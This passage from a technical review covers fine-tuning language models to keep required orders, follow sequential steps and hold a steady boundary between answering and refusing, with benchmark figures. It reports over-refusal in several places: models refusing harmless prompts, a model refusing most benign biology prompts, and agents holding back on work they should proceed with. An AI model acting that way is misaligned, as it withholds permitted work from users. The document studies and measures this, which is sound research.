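| Arrange the output in a stated order | "List the invoice lines from the largest amount to the smallest." | Compare the list with the correctly sorted one, position by position |
| Carry out steps in sequence | "Add 20% tax to the total of 186.00 euros, then subtract a 10-euro discount." | The result must be 213.20; subtracting first gives 211.20 |
| Meet every constraint, whatever order the prompt lists them in | "Return only JSON. Use null for missing values.", and the same two sentences swapped | Run the same verifier on both versions and compare the pass rates |

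The tax example works as a test because the order changes the result. If both steps were additions, the total would be the same either way, so checking only the total would not reveal the wrong order.

Developers don't need to train a model to keep JSON keys in one fixed order if their decoding software can enforce it. Training matters more when the order depends on the prompt or the data.

### How scoring can hide a wrong order

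Many scoring programs ignore order. In Python, comparing two parsed JSON objects with `==` returns `True` even if their keys are in different orders, so the invoice answer with reordered keys would pass. For lists, a common method pairs each item with the most similar item in the reference answer, regardless of position. Ferguson and colleagues pair list items by meaning, and VAREX matches table rows without regard to order. This is sensible when order carries no information, but when a specific order is required, a list with the right items still gets full marks in the wrong order.

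Suppose the required list is A, B, C, D, E. The table gives four scores for each of five answers. Pairwise agreement is the share of the ten possible pairs of items that appear in the right order. The longest ordered part is the largest number of items that are in the right order relative to one another.

| Answer | Exact match | Pairwise agreement | Longest ordered part | Set overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
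| A, B, C, D, E | Pass | 10/10 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| A, B, C, E, D | Fail | 9/10 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| E, A, B, C, D | Fail | 6/10 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| E, D, C, B, A | Fail | 0/10 | 1/5 | 5/5 |
| A, B, C, D | Fail | 6/10 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

Set overlap gives the reversed list a perfect score. Pairwise agreement detects the reversal, but its scores need to be compared with 5/10, the average for a random arrangement. In the last row, the four pairs that include the missing E count as wrong. If the program skipped them instead, the incomplete list would score 100%.

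Some scoring tools let the developer choose whether order counts. *Object Aligner* (2026) has one mode for sets, which matches items in any order, and another for plans and rankings, which requires matched items to keep their left-to-right order. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from scientific papers, matches materials in any order but scores processing steps by edit distance, because their order is part of the answer.

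Only exact match measures strict compliance, but partial scores can be better for training. *RoboReason* (2026) used reinforcement learning on ordering tasks for robotics, with six sampled answers per prompt, and settled on pairwise agreement as the reward after trying an all-or-nothing reward and a rank correlation. One likely reason is that an all-or-nothing reward gives a near miss the same score as a reversed list. If a model gets the whole order right 5% of the time, all six answers fail on 74% of prompts, and the reward can't distinguish between them.

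### Arranging items as instructed

In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured how much compliance drops when an instruction specifies an order. They asked 36 models to write a sentence containing four given words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", in the order listed. They used 192 sets of words, all 24 orders of each set and six prompt templates.

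Llama 3.1 405B used 98.9% of the words, but only 74.4% of its sentences had all four in the right order, the best result of any model. Qwen2.5-72B used 97.2% of the words and got the order right in 50.3% of sentences. Removing the phrase "in the specified order" reduced the rates of correct order to 19.0% and 25.6%, respectively, so both models responded to the instruction. For Llama 3.2 1B, the phrase made almost no difference. Some models wrote the same sentence for several orders, which a score based on set overlap would not detect.

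*FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on two more practical tasks. In one, the model played a support agent who had to ask for 10 to 15 pieces of information, one at a time, in the exact order listed. In the other, it had to sort rows of data by one column and copy out the top ones. The table compares three models with and without reasoning.

| Model | Questions in a given order | Sorted table rows |
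|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 52.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Medium Thinking | 53.5% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 63.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 69.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 72.0% | 76.0% |

Reasoning greatly improved sorting but hardly affected the question scores. Sorting requires many comparisons, while asking the questions only requires following a list. A developer who wants a model to sort should therefore probably include the comparisons in the fine-tuning answers, or sort with ordinary code instead. The question scores don't measure order alone, since an altered answer or an extra question also counted as a failure. The same model also played the customer, so some failures may have come from the simulated customer.

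Models also keep a required order less often when the prompt contains other constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time. The models met an alphabetical-order constraint 91% of the time when it was the only one, but averaged 44% across all prompts that included it.

### Carrying out steps in sequence

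*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 tests of sequential instructions, 200 for each of four tasks. One task is to edit a short passage by inserting, replacing and deleting words. The others are answering questions about a text and revising it, solving a mathematics problem in stages, and applying commands that depend on passwords or permissions. Each test has two to six steps, and each step depends on earlier ones, so the researchers judged the whole sequence by its final answer.

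Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 got 91.5% of the mathematics sequences right but only 42.5% of the text edits. Llama3-70B-Instruct got 87.0% and 18.0%. Accuracy fell at later steps for every model, as expected when early mistakes carry forward. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

A model can give the correct final answer even if it got an earlier step wrong. Every text-editing sequence has at least three steps, so if Llama3-70B-Instruct had followed every step in the 18% of sequences it passed, it would have averaged at least 0.54 correct steps before its first error. The reported average is 0.40, so it must have passed some sequences despite an earlier error. Asking the model for the result of each step and checking every result would catch these cases.

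#### Sequential instruction tuning

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, tested whether SFT could help. They started with the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, most of which contain a single task. For each example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct chose whether to split the task in two, add a task before or after it, or leave it unchanged. For instance, "Describe the structure of an atom" might gain a second part about how that structure determines chemical properties. The same model then wrote a new answer. After two rounds of this, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the result.

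The comparison model was fine-tuned on the original tasks, with answers also rewritten by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On a new benchmark of multi-step requests, it addressed every task in 83.4% of its answers, compared with 89.3% for the model fine-tuned on sequential examples. Sequential examples are longer, but the rate was still 87.7% when the total amount of answer text was held equal.

The gain was much larger on a specific sequence. Hu and colleagues trained a model on examples that began "First, translate the input into English, then", and tested it with the same instruction on questions in ten languages. It completed both steps 75.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The skill also carried over to similar steps. A Mistral model trained to repeat a question before answering completed both steps 96% of the time when told to paraphrase the question instead of repeating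 it.

Hu and colleagues also split the sequential examples into 98,000 separate tasks. A model trained on these addressed every task in only 23.1% of the multi-step requests, which suggests that the steps need to appear together in one prompt. However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of keeping them together, because a model trained on the original single-task data reached 83.4%. The splitting itself must have hurt performance, perhaps because fragments such as "then explain how they interact" make little sense alone.

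None of these rates measures order, because an answer counts if it attempts every task, even out of order or incorrectly.

#### Rewarding earlier steps first

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LsrIF*, trained models on prompts that include 10,435 sequential structures of the form "first, then, finally". Their main method is reinforcement learning with a reward that gives less credit for later steps after an earlier one fails. If $r_j$ is 1 when step $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $f_j$ is the number of failures before it, the reward for $m$ steps is

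$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda^{f_j} r_j , \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer that fails the first of three steps and passes the other two gets 0.33, while a plain average would give it 0.67. But the formula doesn't compare positions, so an answer that does all three steps in the wrong order loses nothing unless one of the individual checks covers position.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on a stronger model's answers raised loose prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 73.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the score on Collie, another benchmark of constrained writing, from 46.5 to 34.5. Reinforcement learning raised both scores above the original model's, to 81.5% and 47.6. For a different 7-billion-parameter model, removing the penalty for earlier failures lowered the IFEval score by 2.8 points. The penalty seems useful, but these are overall scores on general benchmarks,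 so they don't show how much better the models became at keeping a required order.

### The order in which a prompt lists its constraints

A list of independent constraints means the same in any order, but models may respond differently when the order changes. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) combined each of 200 requests with ten sets of seven constraints and arranged each set in 12 orders, for a total of 24,000 prompts. They ranked the types of constraint by difficulty, based on how often models failed them. The table shows how Llama3-8B-Instruct did with the easiest constraints first and with the hardest first.

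| How the user gives the constraints | Score | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one message | Constraints met | 53.3% | 61.0% |
| All in one message | Answers that met all seven | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| One message at a time | Constraints met | 44.5% | 70.7% |
| One message at a time | Answers that met all seven | 0.8% | 4.0% |

Putting the hardest constraints first worked better overall, but not for every constraint. In single messages, compliance with a required language rose from 28.2% to 67.1%, and compliance with a ban on commas rose from 23.3% to 53.1%. Compliance with content requirements, such as adding a postscript, fell from 81.2% to 74.6%. The hardest-first order always put the same types of constraint first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of putting certain types, such as the language requirement, early.

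Later evidence doesn't support a general rule about the best position. In a smaller pilot with 14,400 prompts, Chen and colleagues had already found that the best position varied by model and type of instruction. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no correlation between a constraint's position and its pass rate (average strength 0.029).

That result rules out a strong trend from first to last position, but a particular reordering can still affect how often a model violates constraints. *SCHEDBench* (2026) compared the same scheduling problems with their constraints in two orders. The violation rate changed by a median of 4.5 percentage points across models. For five models, the change exceeded the variation between random seeds. These five changes ranged from 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 to 11.6 for Llama 4 Maverick. Developers should therefore test several orders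 on their own model instead of always putting the hardest constraint first.

### Building examples that teach order

Suppose an invoice lists flyers for 120 euros, envelopes for 26 and posters for 40. The training set can include the same lines in another order and ask for three different arrangements:

| Request | Invoice lists flyers, envelopes, posters | Invoice lists posters, flyers, envelopes |
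|---|---|---|
| Largest amount first | Flyers, posters, envelopes | Flyers, posters, envelopes |
| Smallest amount first | Envelopes, posters, flyers | Envelopes, posters, flyers |
| Same order as the invoice | Flyers, envelopes, posters | Posters, flyers, envelopes |

The columns differ only in the requested order, and the rows differ only in the source. As with the key order in the earlier invoice dataset, no single order is always right, so the model has to rely on the request. The source has to vary too, because if every training invoice already listed its largest amount first, a model could copy the lines in their original order and never learn to sort.

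The evidence for these practices is uneven:

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Put several dependent steps in one prompt | Tested by Hu and colleagues, but only for completing the steps |
| Shuffle the items in the source | Tested on related tasks, such as multiple-choice questions with reordered options |
| Vary the requested order, with pairs that differ only in the request | Inference, supported by the Sokoban experiment with changing move names |
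| Shuffle the list of constraints and keep the same answer | Inference from the effects of position |

Brown and McIlroy (2025) ran the closest test for shuffled sources in *Order Independence With Finetuning*. They fine-tuned a model with a prompt format that hides the order of the answer options, which made it more accurate and less sensitive to reordering. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) warns that making a model's answers more stable can reduce their accuracy. This risk is especially clear for ordering tasks, where a model could be perfectly stable by returning the same list for every request, even when that list is wrong.

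The prompts must also define the order completely. If two lines cost the same, "largest first" has two correct answers, and training on both without a rule for ties teaches the model to alternate between them. Sorting text needs a rule too, because dictionary order puts "100" before "20", and many programs put every capital letter before every lower-case one.

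## Can fine-tuning steady the boundary between answering and refusing?

A few hundred training examples can move the boundary between answering and refusing, but a model may still answer a request near that boundary in one run and refuse it in the next. Adding harmless requests that resemble the refused ones to the training data makes the boundary more accurate, but there is less evidence that it makes the model's decisions more consistent between runs.

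Developers have to teach two boundaries. The first separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The second is specific to an application and requires the model to give a prescribed reply when a request is out of scope or the text lacks the answer. For example, the invoice program could have the rule "If the document is not an invoice, return only NOT_AN_INVOICE." Code can check whether the model follows this rule once a person has recorded which documents are invoices. Checking the first boundary usually takes a judge, and people may disagree about where it lies.

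### Pairs that look alike

Both boundaries call for training pairs that look alike but need different responses.

| Boundary | Answer normally | Refuse or give the prescribed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Explain why cycling instead of driving reduces pollution | Explain why blocking a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution |
| Scope | A Harbour Print invoice for 400 flyers | A Harbour Print quotation for 400 flyers |
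| Missing answer | An invoice with a total | The same invoice with the total cut off |

The pairs keep a model from relying on an accidental cue. If every out-of-scope document in the training set came from a firm other than Harbour Print, a model could learn to decline based on the company name. That rule gives the wrong answer for the quotation in the second row.

Examples near the boundary also need consistent labels. A pro-forma invoice, which a firm sends before a sale is final, could reasonably fall on either side. Suppose 70% of the training answers to such documents are NOT_AN_INVOICE, the rest extract the data, and nothing in the documents explains the difference. The loss is then lowest for a model that declines these documents 70% of the time. If that model is run ten times on the same document, the chance that it declines every time is only about 3%. Labeling all pro-forma invoices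 by one written rule fixes this, whether the rule is to decline or to extract.

Similar prompts are hard to separate because a model represents them similarly. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) traces *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, to prompts whose internal representations lie between those of harmful and harmless ones. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts tends to make it refuse these in-between prompts too.

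### A few hundred refusals, and too many

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a small amount of data can shift the boundary between requests a model answers and those it refuses as harmful. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions paired with safe answers written by GPT-3.5, most of them refusals.

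Without safety examples in its training set, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, roughly 2% to 5% of the training set. General ability hardly changed, and two other models behaved similarly.

When trained on data that included 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the total, the model wrongly treated more than half of 50 harmless test prompts as unsafe. These prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", came from an early version of XSTest, a test for over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on unsafe instructions and refusals may learn to react to words instead of meaning. Their safety examples did not pair unsafe instructions with harmless ones containing the same words.

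The form of the examples mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained on such instructions. The training set therefore needs each kind of request in the forms users will write.

### Adding the harmless neighbours

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training Llama 3 8B on near-boundary examples, which are answerable requests that resemble refused ones. They first fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals. The refusals covered unsafe requests as well as questions that were incomplete, had no definite answer, or needed abilities the model lacked, such as opening a web page. The resulting model wrongly refused 31.8% of 379 near-boundary requests. Adding about 1,000 such requests to the training data lowered this to 18.2%, and the model still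 refused 99.2% of unsafe requests.

The problem can also spread to unrelated requests. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline about 2,000 questions on recent events or with unclear dates, it went from refusing almost no general trivia questions to refusing about 15% of them. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events to the training data prevented this increase.

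A few harmless examples that closely match what triggers refusal can reduce needless refusals more than many general ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts cues that training may have tied to refusal from harmful prompts and uses them as harmless examples. In one comparison with Llama 2, training on 248 of these examples led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than training on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The improvement was larger on mathematics and code than on general requests.

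### Over-refusal tests in 2026

XSTest tests for over-refusal with 250 hand-written harmless prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts written by a language model, including a hard subset of about 1,000 chosen by how often models refused them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on ten public prompt sets in August 2026 and found that they refused hardly any prompts in the older over-refusal tests.

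Some providers run a classifier that blocks requests, so a refusal may not come from the model itself. Jordan logged these blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Fine-tuning a model wouldn't change the classifier, so a developer should also count the two separately.

Refusal rates can be much higher for specialist requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of trials on 12 benign biology prompts, each run five times. Framing also had a large effect on some models' refusal rates. Over the whole set, which includes borderline requests, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time with the baseline framing and 86.7% with one alternative.

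Agents also tend to be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives models workplace situations in which they must either take an action or hold back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

In one of these results, Gemini 3.5 Flash's errors were mostly constant and didn't oscillate between trials. It made the right decision in all five trials on 89.6% of cases, and there were no other cases where it was right in most trials. It was nearly always wrong on the rest, so taking a majority vote over several runs wouldn't help, but training on similar cases might.

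These rates don't predict how often a model will refuse ordinary requests, because the tests consist mainly of difficult cases. To estimate that, a developer has to combine error rates from realistic data with the frequency of each kind of request. If 1% of the documents sent to the invoice program are not invoices, and the model correctly rejects all of them but also rejects 2% of real invoices, about two thirds of its NOT_AN_INVOICE replies will be mistakes.

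### FalseReject: a test with a training set

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 15,000 training examples and 1,100 test prompts to reduce and measure over-refusal. One language model wrote harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and another assessed whether they were really unsafe. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model refused. This selection helps explain why models refused 40.5% of the prompts on average, compared with 12.1% of those in XSTest.

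Each training answer separates the harmless readings of a request from the harmful ones, answers the harmless reading in detail, and warns about the harmful one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples of this kind. The table shows their main score, which counts safe partial answers as successes on all prompts, refusals as successes only on harmful prompts, and full answers as successes only on harmless prompts.

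| Model and training data | Harmful prompts (Sorry-Bench) | Harmless: OR-Bench, hard subset | Harmless: FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general data | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with FalseReject | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general data | 91.8% | 53.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with FalseReject | 94.7% | 77.5% | 99.2% |

The near-perfect results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the training and test prompts came from the same process and a safe partial answer to any prompt counts as correct. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything would score 100% in every column without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The gains of 20 to 24 points on OR-Bench are better evidence, since its prompts came from elsewhere, but the scoring has the same weakness there. Counting full and partial answers separately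 after training would show how much of the gain came from each.

### How often the decision changes between runs

Most of these tests report only averages, but Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests (first published in December 2025, revised in October 2026) measures how often the decision on a single request changes. Its results at temperature 0 were introduced earlier. Each of the four models answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance.

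Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* (SSI) is the share of a prompt's answers that fall into its most common category:

$$\text{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses to prompt $p$ in category $c$, and $N$ is 20. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its SSI was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses fall in the same category.

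| Model | Mean SSI | Prompts with any change of decision | Unstable prompts | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

A model can have a high SSI and still be unsafe. A model that complied with a harmful request on all 20 runs would get a perfect score for that request, and Gemma had both the highest stability and the lowest refusal rate.

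The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Of 112 such requests, 89.3% were unstable, with a mean SSI of 0.57. By comparison, 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the self-harm requests were unstable, though there were only 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that the models' training was clear about self-harm but not about whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm. That fits the effect of inconsistent labels, but nobody has examined the models' training data to confirm it. The categories are also rough, because Larsen assigned them afterwards by searching the prompts for keywords.

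Part of the variation comes from temperature. Across the four models, the decision to answer or refuse changed between seeds on an average of 19.4% of prompts at temperature 1 and 7.8% under greedy decoding. Even then, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for only 17.6% of prompts, compared with 73.4% for Llama.

When answers are identical, any difference between their labels must be the judge's error. The judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts with identical answers, but to only 1 of 643 for Llama. Those 9 are the judge errors mentioned earlier among Qwen's 81 changes under greedy decoding. If the judge erred as often on the other prompts, its errors would account for about 51 of the 81 changes. This rough extrapolation suggests that much of Qwen's apparent oscillation at temperature 0 could be measurement error. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably added to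 the error.

The judge's labelling errors can't explain all the changes of decision. For the two models whose answers a second judge also labelled, Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed. The share of prompts with a change of decision fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The study also compares finished models, so it can't show how much of the instability comes from fine-tuning. Running the same test before and after adding matched pairs to the training data would help measure that.

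### Teaching a model to decline what it cannot answer

Which factual questions a model should refuse depends on the model, because one model can answer a question that another can't. *Refusal-aware tuning* therefore bases its labels on the model's own performance. In *R-Tuning*, an early version, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, then fine-tuned the model on these labeled answers.

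LLaMA 7B declined 96.6% of questions with a false premise after R-Tuning, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. None of these questions should be answered, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The results on answerable questions are therefore just as important. On those questions, models trained with R-Tuning were usually better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

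The labels can conflict, however. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) found many pairs of questions that a model represents almost identically, although it got one right and the other wrong. The model is then trained to answer the first and say "I don't know" to the second. The labels also go out of date during training. After Llama 3 8B trained briefly on questions it already answered well, its chance of answering correctly rose for 69% of the questions it had previously been less than 50% likely to get right.

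The CRaFT method drops questions on which the model is improving. From the rest, it keeps the known questions the model answers most confidently and the unknown ones it answers least confidently. The table shows how CRaFT affects Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
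| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, and it has the best combined score of these methods. But CRaFT made the model decline far more questions than the simpler labels did, and correct answers fell by almost as much as wrong ones. Whether CRaFT is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

The invoice program needs a different rule because whether it should answer depends on the document, not on what the model learned in pretraining. A model might correctly guess Harbour Print's usual payment terms, but it should still return null if the invoice gives no due date. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) covers an intermediate case, in which a system looks up texts before answering and the model is trained to decline when neither its own knowledge nor those texts provide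 the answer. For strict extraction, the training labels should depend on the document alone.

### A token for the decision

Refusal tokens separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the answer. In Jain and colleagues' method, every training answer begins with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an ordinary response. The fine-tuned model then produces one of these tokens before its answer, and the probability of the refusal token indicates how likely the model is to refuse.

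A developer can set a threshold for the refusal token's probability without retraining the model. Suppose the model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.3 for a request. With ordinary sampling, it starts with that token on 30% of runs. With a threshold of 0.5 it never does, and with a threshold of 0.1 it always does. If the probability is close to the threshold, rewording the prompt can still switch the model between answering and refusing.

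Even with ordinary sampling, training with the tokens reduced wrong refusals of near-boundary requests from 18.2% to 13.3%. When Jain and colleagues ran 1,379 requests five times each, the model either refused all five times or responded all five times on 87% of requests, compared with 81% for a model trained without the tokens. This is one of the few direct measurements of whether a training method makes refusals more consistent.

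In one full run, 75 of 1,371 responses, about 5%, didn't match their first token. Many of these contained a statement that the model has no opinions, followed by an answer anyway. Software that relies on the token still needs to check the text.

Using a separate token for each category of refusal gives finer control. Lowering the threshold for two categories with low refusal rates raised correct refusals in them by 5 and 8 percentage points and hardly affected answerable requests. With a single refusal token, the same threshold roughly doubled wrong refusals. For the invoice program, one token could stand for out-of-scope documents and another for harmful requests.

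### Consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same response when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a simple version that uses ordinary SFT:

1. The model answers a plain prompt.
2. The developer adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as the user's opinion about the right answer.
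3. Fine-tuning trains the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt.

This training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's wrong opinion and more likely to keep refusing when a prompt contained misleading additions. A second version, which trains the model to match internal activations instead of words, was equally effective at stopping the model from adopting wrong opinions but less effective at maintaining refusals.

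Because the model writes its own training answers, they match its current abilities and the developer's current rules. In the tests with users' opinions, training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 gave worse results for almost every model. However, the method can only spread behaviour the model already has. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes evidence that it can also make existing faults worse. If the invoice model already extracts data from quotations, consistency training would teach it to do so however the request is worded, so the developer needs to check the plain answers before training.

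Consistency training also has to work alongside matched pairs, which train the model to respond differently to similar prompts. The model should give the same response when a greeting is added, but a different one when "Invoice" is replaced with "Quotation". The developer has to decide which changes matter before generating variations.

### When training for another task moves the boundary

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even when no example concerns safety. One defence, described earlier, is to leave the safety prompt out of training and restore it when the model is used. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on mathematics, engineering, law and computer security, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers in adversarial tests.

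With small amounts of training on school mathematics, the methods hardly differed. With 200,000 tokens or more, SFT and DPO weakened refusals the most. For the other subjects, the evidence that the method matters is weaker. Averaged over all amounts of training, the rate of harmful answers ranged only from 10.8% to 12.4% across methods, and the margins of error overlapped. Some methods also received pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which plain SFT did not, so the training data differed as well as the method. The next section covers another approach, which applies limits to each training example.

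For a developer, the practical step is to repeat the refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds that only teach a format.

### Safe partial answers and their cost

Many requests have both harmless and harmful uses, and choosing between full compliance and refusal works badly for them. If someone is locked out of a safe, a model can help them prove ownership and find a locksmith, even if it won't explain how to defeat the lock. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's account of its training for GPT-5, argues that a model should be judged by the safety of what it writes instead of by a guess at the user's intent. Training combines SFT on written policies with rewards for answers that are both safe and useful. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on requests with both kinds of use, made mistakes that were less severe and was much more helpful. Other differences between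 the two models may explain some of the gains, but the paper also reports improvements in controlled experiments.

The drawback is less predictability, because a third kind of response creates two boundaries instead of one. In Larsen's results with three categories, the decision changed on 24.9% of prompts, averaged over the four models. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced this to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance reduced it to 17.8%. So on more than half of the prompts where the decision changed, the model only moved between refusing and answering in part. Larsen did not test models trained specifically to give safe partial answers, which might be steadier.

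Partial answers are also harder to verify. Larsen's two judges disagreed on 3,813 of about 35,000 answers, and in three quarters of those cases one judge had labelled the answer partial. A developer who rewards or filters partial answers would therefore add more labelling errors to the training data.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more useful by adding an explanation and safe alternatives, while leaving the decision to refuse unchanged. Separating the decision from the explanation would also suit software. The invoice model could return `{"status": "declined", "reason": "This is a quotation, not an invoice."}` for every document outside its scope. The program would act on the status, which has only a few permitted values, and a clerk could read the reason.

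## What do preferences, rewards and per-example limits add to imitation?

SFT shows a model only correct answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning also use the answers that fail, so they can raise compliance above the rate found in the examples. They can also overshoot and produce a model that meets every constraint but neglects the task. Without using rewards, a developer can limit how badly the model may do on any single training example, or leave the model unchanged and discard failed answers when the model is in use.

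### One prompt, four answers, three training signals

Suppose a model answers the invoice prompt four times and produces the exact answer once and each of the three familiar faults once. A verifier passes only the exact answer. Each training method uses the verdicts differently:

| Answer | Verdict | SFT | DPO | RLVR reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Pass | Training target | Preferred answer in three pairs | 1 | +1.73 |
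| Wrapped in a sentence | Fail | Discarded | Rejected answer in one pair | 0 | −0.58 |
| Keys reordered | Fail | Discarded | Rejected answer in one pair | 0 | −0.58 |
| Missing value invented | Fail | Discarded | Rejected answer in one pair | 0 | −0.58 |

SFT makes unwanted openings such as "Here is" less probable only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. The data also doesn't show that an invented date is a worse mistake than an extra space.

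DPO adds that comparison. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. The loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the exact answer becomes 1.5 times as probable as before and the wrapped one half as probable, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.64. The loss depends only on the ratio of these two factors, so it would also fall to 0.64 if the exact answer became half as probable and the wrapped one a sixth as probable. DPO can therefore make a compliant answer less likely.

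The model also learns from any other difference between the two answers in a pair. The exact and wrapped answers make a good pair because they differ only in the friendly sentence. In the IFEval++ experiment described earlier, many pairs probably differed mainly in length, and DPO did worse than SFT.

RLVR scores answers that the model has just written. The studies below mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. The result is the *advantage*,

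$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)} .$$

In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in the other answers. The model then writes new answers, so unlike in SFT, it trains on its own current mistakes and on text that continues from its own earlier words.

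Rewards also change the goal of training. SFT pulls a model towards the compliance rate of its examples, but the average reward equals the model's own compliance rate $p$, so it is highest when $p = 1$.

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same reward. With 16 answers per prompt, this happens 19% of the time if the model complies on 90% of runs, and 85% of the time if it complies on 99% or on 1%. GRPO therefore has the most effect on prompts where the model complies only some of the time. Learning slows down as compliance approaches 100%, and GRPO can hardly teach behaviour that the model almost never shows.

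To see how much room for improvement remained after SFT, Peng and colleagues sampled answers to IFEval prompts from two fine-tuned models and measured the share of prompts with at least one compliant answer. That share was more than 20 percentage points higher with 64 samples per prompt than with one. So for many prompts, the models could already produce a compliant answer but usually didn't.

### IFBench: constraints from outside the training set

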